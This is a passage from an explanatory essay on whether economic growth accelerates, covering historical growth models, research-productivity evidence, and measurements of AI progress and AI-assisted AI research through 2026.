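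Falling fertility explains little of the early slowdown. Between the 1960s and the 1980s, population growth fell only from 2.0% to 1.8% a year in De Long's series, while growth in income per person fell from 3.0% to 1.4%. Part of the earlier boom came from countries such as Japan catching up with the richest economies, where growth has been steady for much longer. Growth in these countries slowed as they closed the gap. Over a longer period, fewer births also weaken the feedback from output to ideas.

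Machines that do people's work could restore the feedback. Coefficient Giving's *Could advanced AI drive explosive economic growth* explains that with fast enough automation, capital and technology could produce accelerating growth without more people. It calls growth of 30% a year by 2100 "plausible but far from certain", and notes that the world economy has never grown nearly that fast.

Hanson's three-mode model also predicted faster growth than the world has had. In the model, the industrial transition is only half complete in 2020, when growth should have been about 5.5% a year and still rising. His fitted values imply that output should have doubled within about 13 years of 2000. It took 19 years, or about 16 if we keep adding De Long's allowance for new goods.

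### A curve or a few steps

In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020), Ben Garfinkel argued that we know little about growth rates before modern times. He thinks we can't tell from the data whether growth rose smoothly or jumped a few times, so the data give us less reason to expect explosive growth.

Comparing De Long's series with both accounts shows the difficulty. The table gives output's average doubling time in each period. The curve column uses a hyperbola without shocks, with B at 0.55, that reaches infinity in 2047. The last column uses Hanson's three modes.

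| Period | De Long's series (years) | Smooth curve (years) | Three modes (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000–5000 BC | 10,700 | 3,600 | 13,700 |
| 5000–3000 BC | 1,230 | 2,300 | 1,160 |
| 3000–1000 BC | 1,000 | 1,500 | 920 |
| 1000 BC–AD 1 | 650 | 960 | 910 |
| AD 1–1000 | 1,070 | 570 | 910 |
| 1000–1500 | 680 | 300 | 800 |
| 1500–1800 | 190 | 140 | 170 |

Hanson's three-mode model fits more closely than the plain curve in every row. Output grew at nearly the same average rate from 5000 BC to AD 1 as from AD 1 to 1500, with ups and downs but no clear acceleration. However, Hanson fitted his model to almost exactly these figures, and it has eight adjustable parameters while the plain curve has three, so any such comparison should favour his model somewhat.

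A more serious problem is that the first step depends on one uncertain estimate, the population around 5000 BC. De Long mentions that Blaxter put it about eight times higher than everyone else did. With about 40 million people instead of 5 million, population doubled every 1,500 years before 5000 BC and every 2,400 years from then until AD 1, so the speedup attributed to farming becomes a slowdown. Blaxter may well be wrong, but the example shows how much depends on estimates that have little direct evidence.

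Garfinkel also estimated B from population figures up to 1700 and got a range of roughly −0.2 to 0.5. That range includes zero, which would mean exponential growth, and values only a little below Roodman's estimate. Garfinkel added that the data were too poor for the result to mean much. Roodman replied that the important question is whether B is above zero, not whether it is exactly one.

In the same discussion, Paul Christiano, an AI researcher, used a calculation to defend the claim that growth had accelerated. Suppose output grew fivefold between AD 1 and 1700. At that rate, it would have grown about 13,000-fold over the previous ten thousand years, far more than anyone believes, so growth must have sped up. But if the early figures are wrong and output only doubled between AD 1 and 1500, the same calculation gives about a hundredfold increase, which is much more plausible. Even if growth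 did speed up, it could have done so in one step when farming began.

Garfinkel finds steps plausible partly because foraging, farming and industrial societies seem to grow for different reasons. Mobile foragers could not build up much capital. Farmers could clear land, breed better crops and keep more draught animals, so farming societies could grow without much invention. Industrial societies use fossil fuels and have mass education and organised research. He thinks these three developments arose within the same few centuries and reinforced each other. The economic historian Robert Allen argues that trade raised English wages, and that high wages together with cheap coal made labour-saving machines worth inventing.

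Christiano objected that a long list of causes makes a sudden jump less likely, unless something made them all change together. Many separate improvements at different times would add up to a fairly smooth rise. He found a jump easier to explain for farming, where farmed food overtakes foraged food.

Roodman partly agrees with Garfinkel. Fitted to data up to 1700, his model gave only about a 10% chance that output in 1820 would be as high as it actually was, and he accepts that growth may speed up in episodes. But he doubts that this makes an explosion less likely. If each new growth mode is a hundred times faster than the last and lasts for a similar number of doublings, the modes get shorter so quickly that infinitely many fit into a finite time. Hanson predicts only one more mode and expects growth to reach physical limits soon afterwards. Two past jumps are also too few to show that there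 will be a third.

### What could decide between them

The two accounts differ on how growth would become much faster. On Roodman's curve, the growth rate rises with output, so there should be decades of growth at 5%, then 7%, then 10% before anything very strange happens. On Hanson's account, growth can look ordinary until shortly before the jump. In *Testing My Growth Model*, he predicts a change within five years to an economy that doubles every month or faster. In his illustration of a jump beginning in 2041, the new mode raises that year's growth rate by only 6%, say from 4% to 4.24%. By 2047, the economy has grown by a larger factor than in the previous two million years.

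World growth over the next few decades will therefore be a much better test of Roodman's model than of Hanson's. If growth stays near 3% until the 2040s, output will roughly double without the acceleration that B = 0.55 requires, and the fitted date will have to move again. The same record would count against the gradual acceleration that Hanson's model predicts within the industrial mode, but not against a later jump. His idea of a fourth mode is hard to refute because it could still be right after a century of ordinary growth.

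The length of the slowdown is better measured in doublings of output than in years. Output has doubled more than twice since 1970 without its growth rate rising, and Christiano accepts that decades of this make continued stagnation more likely. But in De Long's series, output doubled about three times between 1000 BC and AD 1500 with no lasting acceleration, and then growth sped up sharply. If those figures are roughly right, the present slowdown is not yet unusual.

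Better evidence about the past would have to come from sources other than the familiar population estimates. Archaeologists can count radiocarbon-dated remains from each period as a rough guide to how many people lived in a region. Studies of this kind collected by Garfinkel suggest that growth surged at different times in different places, usually when intensive farming began. If the surges were sharp within regions, the world total could still look smooth because it combines surges that happened at different times.

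That evidence has problems too. Garfinkel thought there was about a one-in-three chance that the radiocarbon data are almost useless for this purpose, and Christiano suspected that researchers date the start of "intensive" farming by looking for the surge. Separate output histories for each continent would help, since they could provide independent tests of the same equation. Roodman considered using them, but the standard population source has figures for the Americas at only seven dates through 1500, and Eurasia makes up so much of the world total that analysing it separately changes little.

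## Industrial research: more effort for the same growth rate

Growth at the technological frontier looks much steadier than growth worldwide. Income per person in the United States has risen by an average of 1.7% a year since 1820, according to Roodman, or about thirtyfold over two centuries. Over the same period, research changed from the work of scattered inventors into an industry. If growth comes from new ideas and far more people are looking for them, the growth rate should have risen.

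American population growth fell from 2.9% a year in the 1820s to 0.7% in the 2010s, so steady population growth can't explain the steady rise in income. Roodman thinks economists have a simpler explanation for the long acceleration before modern times than for the near-constant growth since.

### An equation for ideas

The most widely used explanation comes from the economist Charles Jones, who put the number of researchers and the difficulty of their work into one equation. Jones (1999), in *Was an Industrial Revolution Inevitable?*, uses a version of it to simulate history since 25,000 BC. With A as the level of technology,

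dA/dt = δ × L^λ × A^(1−β)

The left side is the amount added to technology per year. L is the number of researchers, and δ is a constant for how productive they are. The exponent λ accounts for researchers making the same discoveries. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers find twice as many ideas, but if λ is 0.5, they find only 1.41 times as many.

The exponent β measures how much harder it becomes to improve technology by a given percentage as technology advances. (Jones writes φ for 1 − β.) If β is 0, a fixed number of researchers adds the same percentage every year. If β is 1, they add the same amount every year, which is a smaller and smaller percentage. If β is above 1, the amount they add also shrinks every year.

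Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate:

growth rate of A = δ × L^λ / A^β

With a fixed number of researchers, this is the growth equation with B = −β, so growth slows whenever β is positive. To keep the growth rate constant, L^λ has to rise as fast as A^β. The first grows at λ times the growth rate of L and the second at β times the growth rate of A, so in steady growth

growth rate of A = (λ/β) × growth rate of L

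If research effort grows by 4% a year and λ/β is 0.5, technology grows by 2% a year. Technology then doubles every 35 years, and research effort quadruples in the same time. Technology's growth rate depends on how fast research effort grows, not on how large it is.

Many earlier models set β to exactly zero, which lets a constant number of researchers sustain exponential growth. Horii (2025) objects in *Non-Exponential Growth Theory* that no detailed evidence supports such a precise value. If β were zero, the growth rate would also have risen with the number of researchers, and it did not.

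### Research effort in practice

*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) measures how much research it takes to sustain a given growth rate. It divides research spending by the wage of highly skilled workers to estimate how many researchers the money could pay for, then divides the growth rate by that number to get research productivity. If 2% growth once took 1,000 researchers and now takes 10,000, research productivity has fallen tenfold.

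In the American economy as a whole, research effort rose 23-fold between the 1930s and the 2000s, or 4.3% a year. Growth slowed somewhat, so research productivity fell by a factor of 41, or about 5% a year. At that rate, it halves roughly every 14 years.

A national total could mislead if the extra effort went into new products instead of improving old ones, because the effort per product might then be constant. The researchers therefore looked at narrower fields. Yields of corn, soybeans, cotton and wheat kept rising, but the productivity of research on their seeds fell by about 5% a year on average. In medicine, they compared years of life saved with the number of published clinical trials. Between 1985 and 2006, the years of life saved per 100,000 people fell from more than eight for each cancer trial to about one. The decline isn't universal, though, since the productivity of cancer research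 had risen in the decade before that. What's New Under the Sun's *Innovation gets (mostly) harder* reviews this and other evidence and describes the same general pattern of rising effort.

If λ is 1, the figures for the whole economy imply that β is about 3.1. This means that after productivity doubles, the next 1% improvement takes nearly nine times as many researchers as before. The data mainly determine the ratio of λ to β, so with more duplication, λ and β would both be lower.

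### Moore's law

Computer chips are a good test of feedback because engineers design new chips with software that runs on earlier ones. Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, or grows by about 35% a year. The doublings kept to roughly the same schedule for four decades, while Bloom and colleagues found that each one came to require more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. If better chips had made chip research much more productive overall, the doublings should have come faster.

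Chip density rose more than three-million-fold between 1971 and 2014, while research effort rose only 18-fold. Over about 22 doublings, that means each doubling took about 14% more researchers than the one before. With λ at 1, β is about 0.2, far lower than for the whole economy. If research effort had grown in proportion to chip density, feedback could easily have overcome this small rise in difficulty. B would have been 1 − 0.2, or 0.8, and density would have headed for infinity.

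There are two possible explanations for why the feedback was too weak to speed up progress. Faster computers may have helped with only part of the work, so that progress depended mainly on how many people did the rest. Or they may have helped a great deal, while the problems became harder at nearly the same rate. The spending measure can't distinguish between these explanations, because it counts a design computer by its price. A computer a thousand times faster than its predecessor counts as the same amount of effort if it costs the same. If it did a thousand times as much useful work, the true difficulty of chip research rose by much more than a factor of 18.

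The direction of causation is also uncertain. Chip makers planned around the two-year schedule, and a company that fell behind had good reason to hire more engineers, so the growth rate may have been steady partly because it was a target.

The blog Nintil points out that including Intel sharply lowers the estimated growth of research productivity. Perhaps some companies became worse at research without ideas becoming harder to find. But Bloom and colleagues use a baseline near the middle of their estimates, and the decline in other fields makes it less likely that Intel explains the whole pattern.

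A more basic objection concerns how progress is measured. Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* responds to an earlier draft, which gave the figure as 25 instead of 18. It notes that 25 doublings had made chips 32 million times as dense, and finds it unsurprising that going from 32 million to 64 million times the original density would take 25 times as many researchers as going from one to two. In absolute terms, each researcher was adding over a million times as much density as before. Equitable Growth's *Should-Read* adds that ideas get harder to find only if we measure progress in percentages, and questions why that should be the benchmark.

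This is a fair criticism of the word "harder". It doesn't change the finding that exponential growth in chip density required ever more research.

### Constant additions instead of constant percentages

Some economists argue that productivity in the economy as a whole has not grown exponentially. They measure it by total factor productivity, the part of output that the amounts of capital and labour don't explain. *Additive Growth* (Philippon, 2022) finds that American productivity has grown almost linearly since the Second World War, rising each year by about 0.0245 times its 1947 level.

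The growth rate is therefore 0.0245 / A, so B = −1. It starts at 2.45% a year, halves by about 1988, when productivity has doubled, and falls to 1% after sixty years. Philippon sees no slowdown since the 1970s, because productivity kept rising by the same amount each year, although economists have long puzzled over the fall in its growth rate.

To test this, Philippon fitted a straight line and an exponential to the data from 1947 to 1983 and extended both to 2019. Both fitted the early years about equally well, but the straight line was much closer to the data after 1983. He also made rolling forecasts from 1890 onwards, revising each model's trend as new data arrived. The exponential model's typical error was 24% larger than the straight-line model's for forecasts ten years ahead and 44% larger for forecasts twenty years ahead.

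*Is Growth Additive?* (Jones, López-Salido and Philippon, 2026) formally compared the exponential and additive models. (Its lead author, Callum Jones, is not the Charles Jones of the ideas equation.) The comparison started with a 90% weight on the exponential model and 10% on the additive model. Each model repeatedly produced a probability forecast of productivity ten years ahead, and its weight rose when it had given the actual result a higher probability than the other model had. The trend in each model could change over time. The additive model's weight stayed near 10% until about the 1970s, then rose close to 100%, with a short dip in the 2000s.

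The usual method can turn a small advantage in noisy data into near certainty, so Jones and colleagues made the weights respond more slowly. They also acknowledge that they compared only two models. The comparison counts against exponential growth, but they could not rule out a path that bends upwards more gently, with B between −1 and 0.

Other countries show much the same pattern. From 1950 to 2022, the additive model made better ten-year forecasts than the exponential model in 22 of 23 countries, and its typical error was a little over half as large. (The text names Ireland as the exception, but the table of errors shows Greece.) Productivity also rose along nearly straight lines in Korea and Taiwan during their years of "miracle growth". The evidence for China is ambiguous because growth there changed abruptly around 1980.

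Professional forecasts provide weaker support for the additive model. Jones and colleagues converted ten-year forecasts of labour productivity, made between 1992 and 2022, into forecasts of total factor productivity, and found them much closer to the additive model. But if productivity starts out growing by 1% a year, it rises by 10.5% over ten years under exponential growth and by 10% under additive growth. That half-point gap is too small to show which kind of growth the forecasters had in mind. They may have assumed exponential growth and lowered the rate after years of disappointing results.

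### Objections to the straight line

The whole record looks like a series of straight lines, each steeper than the last, rather than a single line. Jones and colleagues estimate that the yearly addition to American productivity rose from about 0.02 to 0.07 between the 1930s and 1950, on a scale where productivity in 1890 equals 1. Philippon finds two earlier breaks in British incomes, one between 1650 and 1700 and another around 1830, and links such breaks to very widely used technologies, such as electricity. This pattern resembles Hanson's growth modes, except that growth within each period is linear here.

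Horii objects that a steady long-run growth rate would require the slope of the line to rise exponentially from one break to the next. The additive model describes growth between breaks but doesn't explain the breaks, which account for most long-run growth. A forecaster using the model in 1930 would have badly underestimated growth over the next twenty years.

If productivity rises in a straight line, income curves upward, because better technology makes it worthwhile to invest in more machines, which raise output further. With Philippon's figure of 0.3 for capital's share of income, output per hour rises roughly as the 1.43rd power of productivity. The yearly additions to income therefore increase, but the growth rate still falls. For output per hour, B is about −0.7.

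In Horii's own explanation, measured income can grow exponentially even if nothing in the economy does. Statisticians compare what people buy in two consecutive years at a common set of prices, calculate the percentage growth, and link these percentages into a long series. Suppose a constant number of new products appears every year, and each product sells more and more for a while, gets cheaper and finally disappears. Statisticians value the increase in its sales at high prices and the later decrease at low prices, so they record a net gain. If every generation of products follows the same course, the percentage gain is the same every year and the linked series grows exponentially. Horii doesn't think the statistics necessarily overstate progress, because people may value new products even more than the statistics imply.

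Jones and colleagues acknowledge that the research puzzle remains even if productivity rises by a constant amount each year rather than a constant percentage. If research effort has risen more than twentyfold while the yearly gain has stayed the same, each researcher adds less than a twentieth as much as before. In that case, ideas have become harder to find even when gains are measured as amounts rather than percentages, and β must be well above 1.

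Research effort may have risen by considerably less than the 23-fold figure suggests. Jones and colleagues say that formal research spending covers only a fraction of all innovation, and that figures from before the Second World War are usually missing. Mechanics and farmers may once have done much of the work, through informal tinkering, that laboratories do now. This explanation is much less convincing for chips, because that industry has relied on formal research from the start.

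### Why richer countries don't automatically get more researchers

In Kremer's model of earlier history, a 1% improvement in technology supported about 3% more people, so research effort could grow faster than the difficulty of research as long as β was below about 3. Once families became smaller, better technology no longer led to population growth in this way.

A richer country can spend more on research, but researchers' wages rise along with everyone else's. If income per person doubles and the country spends the same share of it on research, the research budget per person and the cost of each researcher both double, so the number of researchers stays the same. In Jones's model, the share of workers who look for ideas equals the share of output that pays for invention. The number of researchers can then grow only if the workforce grows or society devotes a larger share of output to research.

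In Jones's simulation, people in the twentieth century produce 110,000 times as many new ideas per year as people did in 25,000 BC. A larger population accounts for a factor of 108, and help from earlier ideas accounts for a factor of 4. The remaining factor of 245 comes from a rise in the share of resources that goes to inventors, which Jones attributes to better property rights. He adjusted this share to make the simulation match the population record, so 245 is a model-based estimate rather than a measurement. Even so, it suggests that most of the increase in research effort may have come from changes in institutions.

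That source of growth has a limit, because the share of a country's workers who do research can't exceed 100%. The table shows what would happen under Jones's equation if research effort started growing at a different rate. It assumes that λ = 1, β = 2 and technology is growing by 2% a year before the change.

| Research effort from year 0 | Growth in year 0 | Year 25 | Year 50 | Year 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
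| Keeps growing 4% a year | 2% | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| Stops growing | 2% | 1% | 0.7% | 0.4% |
| Doubles at once, then grows 4% a year | 4% | 2.5% | 2.1% | 2.0% |
| Grows 8% a year | 2% | 3.5% | 3.9% | 4.0% |

The single doubling of effort speeds up growth for a few decades and leaves technology about 41% more advanced than it would have been. Only a lasting change in how fast effort grows has a lasting effect on the growth rate.

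If this account is right, growth may have been steady for two centuries because research effort and the difficulty of research grew at rates that offset each other. The steadiness therefore isn't evidence that the economy has a natural growth rate. Roodman argues on similar grounds that growth can accelerate despite falling returns to research, provided that higher output increases every input. In the modern economy, higher output doesn't increase labour, but that would change if machines could replace researchers.

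## Measured AI progress to 2026

AI developers now use their own systems as programmers and research assistants, so better AI can do some of the work of finding the next improvement. The modern economy has lacked this link from output to research effort. It is hard to tell how much the link has changed the growth rate so far, partly because capability has no natural unit. In *General capability*, Lewis (2026) finds this problem in every measure of AI.

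Most of the debate relies on two measures. The research group METR rates AI systems by how long people take to do the tasks the systems can complete, and on that scale progress looks exponential. The research institute Epoch AI combines many tests into one score, which has lately risen in a nearly straight line.

### Human working time as a yardstick

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) introduced the 50% time horizon of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. The horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person needs, that an AI system has a 50% chance of completing.

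METR's January 2026 suite has 228 tasks, mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take a person about a second and the longest more than 20 hours. METR pays professionals to do the tasks as quickly as they can and averages the successful times. If nobody has finished a task, it uses an estimate. An AI system then attempts each task several times, and METR fits a curve to the results:

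probability of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the time a human needs for the task, h is the 50% horizon (the value of t at which the probability of success is one half), and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β), which can be much shorter than h. For Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, h is about 12 hours but the 80% horizon is a little over one hour.

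METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a 12-hour horizon measures how difficult a task is, not how long the system can work alone, and that AI systems usually finish several times faster than people. The human times come from people new to the project, like freelancers, who take longer than someone who knows it well.

### A faster trend on a nearly exhausted test

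In January 2026, METR (2026) re-estimated its trend with more tasks, including more long ones. The table compares doubling times on the old and new suites. (The new figure for 2019 onwards still uses old estimates for models from before 2023.)

| Models released | Doubling time, old suite | Doubling time, new suite | Growth in a year, new suite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days | 3.6-fold |
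| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 7-fold |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17-fold |

At face value, the growth rate since 2024 is more than twice the average since 2019, which is accelerating growth in the strict sense. But some of the speedup came from the choice of tasks. The new suite lowered the measured horizons of two versions of GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, by 35% and 57%, and raised that of GPT-5, from 2025, by 55%. This made the trend steeper even though the models had not changed. METR considers the new suite an improvement but accepts that it measures something slightly different from the old one. METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more.

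For models released up to March 2025, METR found that an exponential curve fit the data much better than a straight line or a hyperbola. That comparison includes little of the later speedup, so it doesn't rule out a change in the trend since then.

METR also found that its fitting procedure mistakenly penalised large values of the slope β. This made every curve too shallow and overstated the task length at which the strongest models succeed 50% of the time. The correction of 3 March 2026 lowered recent horizons by up to 20% and earlier ones by less (METR, 2026). A 20% cut removes only about a third of a doubling, so the speedup is slightly smaller but doesn't disappear.

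The bigger problem is that the best models now pass most of the tasks. Because they fail few of the long ones, the estimate depends on results that should hardly matter. When METR changed all of Opus 4.6's failures on tasks shorter than 15 minutes to successes, the model's 50% horizon *fell* from 12 hours to 9, because the curve no longer had to be shallow to allow for failures on easy tasks. Leaving out METR's public tasks cut the horizon to 7 hours 11 minutes. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives the 95% confidence interval as 5.3 to 66 hours.

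No task in METR's task suite takes a person more than 30 hours. In May 2026 METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that values above 16 hours are unreliable. This makes it harder to tell whether growth is exponential or hyperbolic, because the two curves differ most in the latest data.

METR's next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), came out in November and used much longer and more open-ended tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reported that some capabilities were still improving exponentially, but that the models did worse where success depended on judgment. For example, METR asked the models to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff found none of the designs useful. Progress on tasks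 that a computer can mark may therefore overstate progress in research, which also involves deciding what is worth doing.

### Fifteen points a year

Epoch AI estimates that the best score on its Capabilities Index rose about 15 points a year after April 2024, about 90% faster than before. In September 2026, it estimated a rise of 14 points a year over the previous two years. The index therefore shows one increase in pace, followed by steady gains.

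This is compatible with exponential growth in time horizons. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam cites a rule of thumb that five points on the index correspond to one doubling of the 80% time horizon. At 15 points a year, the horizon doubles three times a year, or once every four months. At the earlier pace of about 8 points a year, it doubles every seven or eight months. Both doubling times are close to METR's, but they don't independently confirm METR's results, because the rule of thumb comes from models that METR had tested.

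Like a chess rating, the index behaves like a logarithm, in this case of the time horizon. For the same models since 2024, B has been about −1 when measured on the index and about zero when measured on the time horizon.

If the time horizon grew hyperbolically, however, it would curve upwards even on the index. At three doublings a year, the horizon grows 64-fold in two years. If B were only 0.1 on the horizon scale, this would have raised the growth rate by about half, and the index's annual gain would have risen from 15 points to about 23. Epoch's later estimate is no higher than its earlier one. For publicly released models, the evidence since 2024 therefore favours roughly exponential growth in time horizons over growth that speeds up as the horizon lengthens.

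An infinite time horizon could simply mean that a system is 100% reliable on the kind of task METR uses, Ord notes, just as a machine that never fails has an infinite mean time between failures. It would not have to mean unlimited intelligence. Suppose a system has a fixed chance of making a fatal mistake in each hour's worth of human work. Its 50% horizon is 13.5 hours if that chance is 5%, 69 hours if it is 1%, about 690 hours if it is 0.1%, and infinite if it is zero. Even with an infinite horizon, the system may be no better at other kinds of problems.

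If the risk of failure were the same every hour, the 80% horizon would be about a third of the 50% horizon. For Opus 4.6 it is about a tenth, so real failures don't follow a fixed hourly risk.

### Money, chips and a new training method

The effort behind AI progress has grown very quickly, so steady exponential growth doesn't show that the progress sustains itself. AI companies are investing a larger share of American output than the Manhattan Project and the Apollo Program combined, according to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026). They have spent the money on more computing power and more staff. Much of the money came from investors, so for most of the record this extra effort came from outside the research loop.

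The increase in pace in 2024 may also have an outside cause, the growing use of reinforcement learning, in which a model practises on problems and learns from whether its answers are right. Newsroom America notes that this method has driven gains in coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers. Progress speeds up while developers give a growing share of their computing power to a productive new method, but the boost is temporary, as it is when an economy moves more of its workers into research.

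Outside effort and feedback are hard to separate, however. Better models attract customers and investors, whose money pays for more chips. Researchers also use more computing power when the models are more useful to them. In October 2026 the median researcher at OpenAI used AI worth $2,400 a day at list prices, 62% more than in September, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). The 90th percentile was $23,000 a day, more than double the September figure. This counts as higher spending, but researchers are unlikely to have used so much AI unless it helped with their work.

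### How much of the research AI does

Developers have published several figures for AI's share of the work. Chan and colleagues report those from Anthropic, and OpenAI measures its own.

| Developer | What it measures | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Share of approved code that AI wrote | Low single digits (January 2025) | Over 80% (May 2026) |
| Anthropic | Share of research and development that AI completed with only high-level human supervision | 1% (March 2026) | 26% (August 2026) |
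| OpenAI | Success of AI agents working alone on research tasks of 2–4 human hours | 23% (March 2026) | 46% (October 2026) |
| OpenAI | The same for tasks of 4–8 human hours | 13% (March 2026) | 35% (October 2026) |

The share of code written by AI is the easiest figure to misread. Suppose a researcher spends half the working week writing code, and AI does 80% of that work with no time needed for checking. This frees 40% of the week, which raises the researcher's output by at most two-thirds. The share can also reach 80% without AI replacing any human work, if people write as much code as before and AI adds four times that amount.

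Anthropic's 26% is closer to a measure of research labour. It covers work that Claude, the company's AI system, "leads" while people supervise, and excludes work in which Claude only assists. But Anthropic used its own models to rate the work. The figure also doesn't measure how important the tasks were or how much slower progress would have been without AI.

OpenAI's success rates for agents vary widely by type of work. In October, agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, 35% at launching them, and 25% at writing code for the systems that run finished models. OpenAI concludes that people are still central to its research.

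Naam uses these data and similar figures from Google to argue that the famous charts exaggerate what AI can do. He estimates that agents reach 80% success only on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. The OpenAI figure already allows for unclear instructions and faulty tools. Projections from benchmark scores give horizons 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam also finds that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than METR's trend would predict.

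The measured growth depends heavily on the choice of 80%. We can draw METR's type of curve through OpenAI's two success rates for each month, placing each group of tasks at the middle of its range on a logarithmic scale. The 50% horizon then rises from about 50 minutes in March to a little over two hours in October, doubling every five months, while the 80% horizon rises only from about 13 minutes to 16. The odds of success improved more on the longer tasks, which made the curve shallower and widened the gap between the two horizons.

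This calculation uses only two data points a month, and it extends the curve well below the two-hour tasks to find the 80% horizon. But it suggests that agents can improve quickly at long tasks while remaining unreliable at short ones. Naam's evidence is a strong reason not to read METR's horizons as the length of everyday research tasks that AI can be trusted with, but it is weaker evidence that progress is slow.

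### Anthropic's faster year

The most direct evidence of feedback comes from METR's outside review of Anthropic. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR examined the company's internal data, including results from unreleased models, and interviewed its staff. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). After allowing for other uncertainties, METR put the speedup at about two, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3.

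METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI but considered that number very uncertain. People still directed the research and mostly used AI as an assistant.

Anthropic had concluded that AI had not caused a sustained doubling of its rate of progress. METR was less sure, and its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) called it plausible that the models Anthropic had by mid-July had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

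The estimates are closer than they look. If progress was 1.9 times as fast and AI accounted for 80% of the extra 0.9, AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times its earlier level. At the top of METR's confidence interval, the same calculation gives 2.4 times. Both companies' researchers could therefore look at much the same evidence and disagree about whether AI had doubled the pace. Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic had already estimated a speedup of at least 1.5 times in its system card for Claude Opus 5.5.

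There are several reasons to be cautious about METR's result. The index consists of tasks that are easy to check. Anthropic's progress before October 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make the next year look fast by comparison. Naam adds that Anthropic was partly catching up with its rivals, which can be easier than moving the frontier. This would help explain how Anthropic's score could speed up while the best score of any company kept rising by about 15 points a year. Naam also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. METR's conclusion about training compute doesn't settle this, because companies also spend on staff, data and experiments.

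Outsiders can't check most of the reasoning in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that this makes the work harder to verify, but argued that publishing the details could help other developers go faster. In his statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he agreed that AI was speeding up research and said it was hard to tell by how much.

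In informal polls, Anthropic employees who used the best internal model gave much higher estimates, reporting that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. METR gave these answers very little weight, since respondents had put little effort into them and one person's faster work doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount. Some of that work may also have to wait for experiments to finish.

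Even if METR is right about the past year, its result fits two of the growth paths. AI may have sped up research by a large amount once, with progress then continuing at a new constant rate, or each better model may raise the growth rate further. Mowshowitz notes that the released models alone could show a single step up with Claude Mythos, but thinks the unreleased ones rule this out. METR did find that AI's contribution was growing, which favours the second path, but one year of partly secret data is little data for estimating a curve.

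### What would show output-dependence

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) gives a formal test of whether AI progress alone is enough to make B positive. The test holds computing hardware and the number of human researchers fixed while AI technology improves. B is above zero if the technology's growth rate keeps rising with its level.

AI can keep speeding up its own progress only if each new model raises research productivity faster than the next improvement gets harder. Suppose each improvement takes 30% more research than the last one of the same size. If each new model lets the same people and chips do 20% more research, progress still slows, but less than it would without AI. If they can do 40% more, each improvement arrives sooner than the last.

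Cunningham and colleagues estimated in September 2026 that the gains from AI had not yet reached the self-sustaining level. Chan and colleagues cite this work and add that newer systems are probably getting close to that level. The estimate is consistent with METR's finding of a large speedup, because Anthropic's computing power and other resources were growing throughout. If they had stopped growing, progress might have slowed even with AI doing a quarter of the research.

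No developer has run Tadepalli's test, and none is likely to, because it would have to stop buying chips. The missing measurement he considers most valuable is how quickly efficiency improves, meaning how fast the computing power needed for a fixed set of tasks falls. A more efficient system can do more research on the same chips. Existing estimates of this rate differ by a factor of ten. In his model, knowing it would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether AI progress can sustain its own acceleration, while knowing all the other inputs would remove only 24%. Chan and colleagues also want companies to report how they divide research spending between people, experiments and running AI researchers, because otherwise the effects of a larger budget can be mistaken for AI speeding up its own progress.

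In a smaller experiment, a company could randomly assign similar research projects to teams using its newest model and teams using one from a year earlier, with equal staff and computing budgets. The difference in results would measure how much a year of AI progress adds to research. The company could repeat the experiment with each new model and track how much research each further improvement takes, to see whether AI's contribution was growing faster than the difficulty of the work.

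## AI systems that do AI research

In the modern economy, better technology doesn't automatically supply more researchers. AI systems that could do all the work of AI researchers would change this. If a developer made its software twice as efficient, it could run twice as many of these systems on the chips it already owned. In a software intelligence explosion, this feedback keeps AI progress accelerating while hardware and human labour stay fixed.

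### Researchers made of software

Let C be the computing power that runs the AI researchers, and A the efficiency of their software, meaning how much research labour each unit of computing power supplies. If AI does all the research, the total research labour is

L = C × A

Ord and Chan and colleagues both substitute this into Jones's equation for ideas, in which technology grows at the rate δ × L^λ / A^β. The result is

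growth rate of A = δ × C^λ × A^(λ−β)

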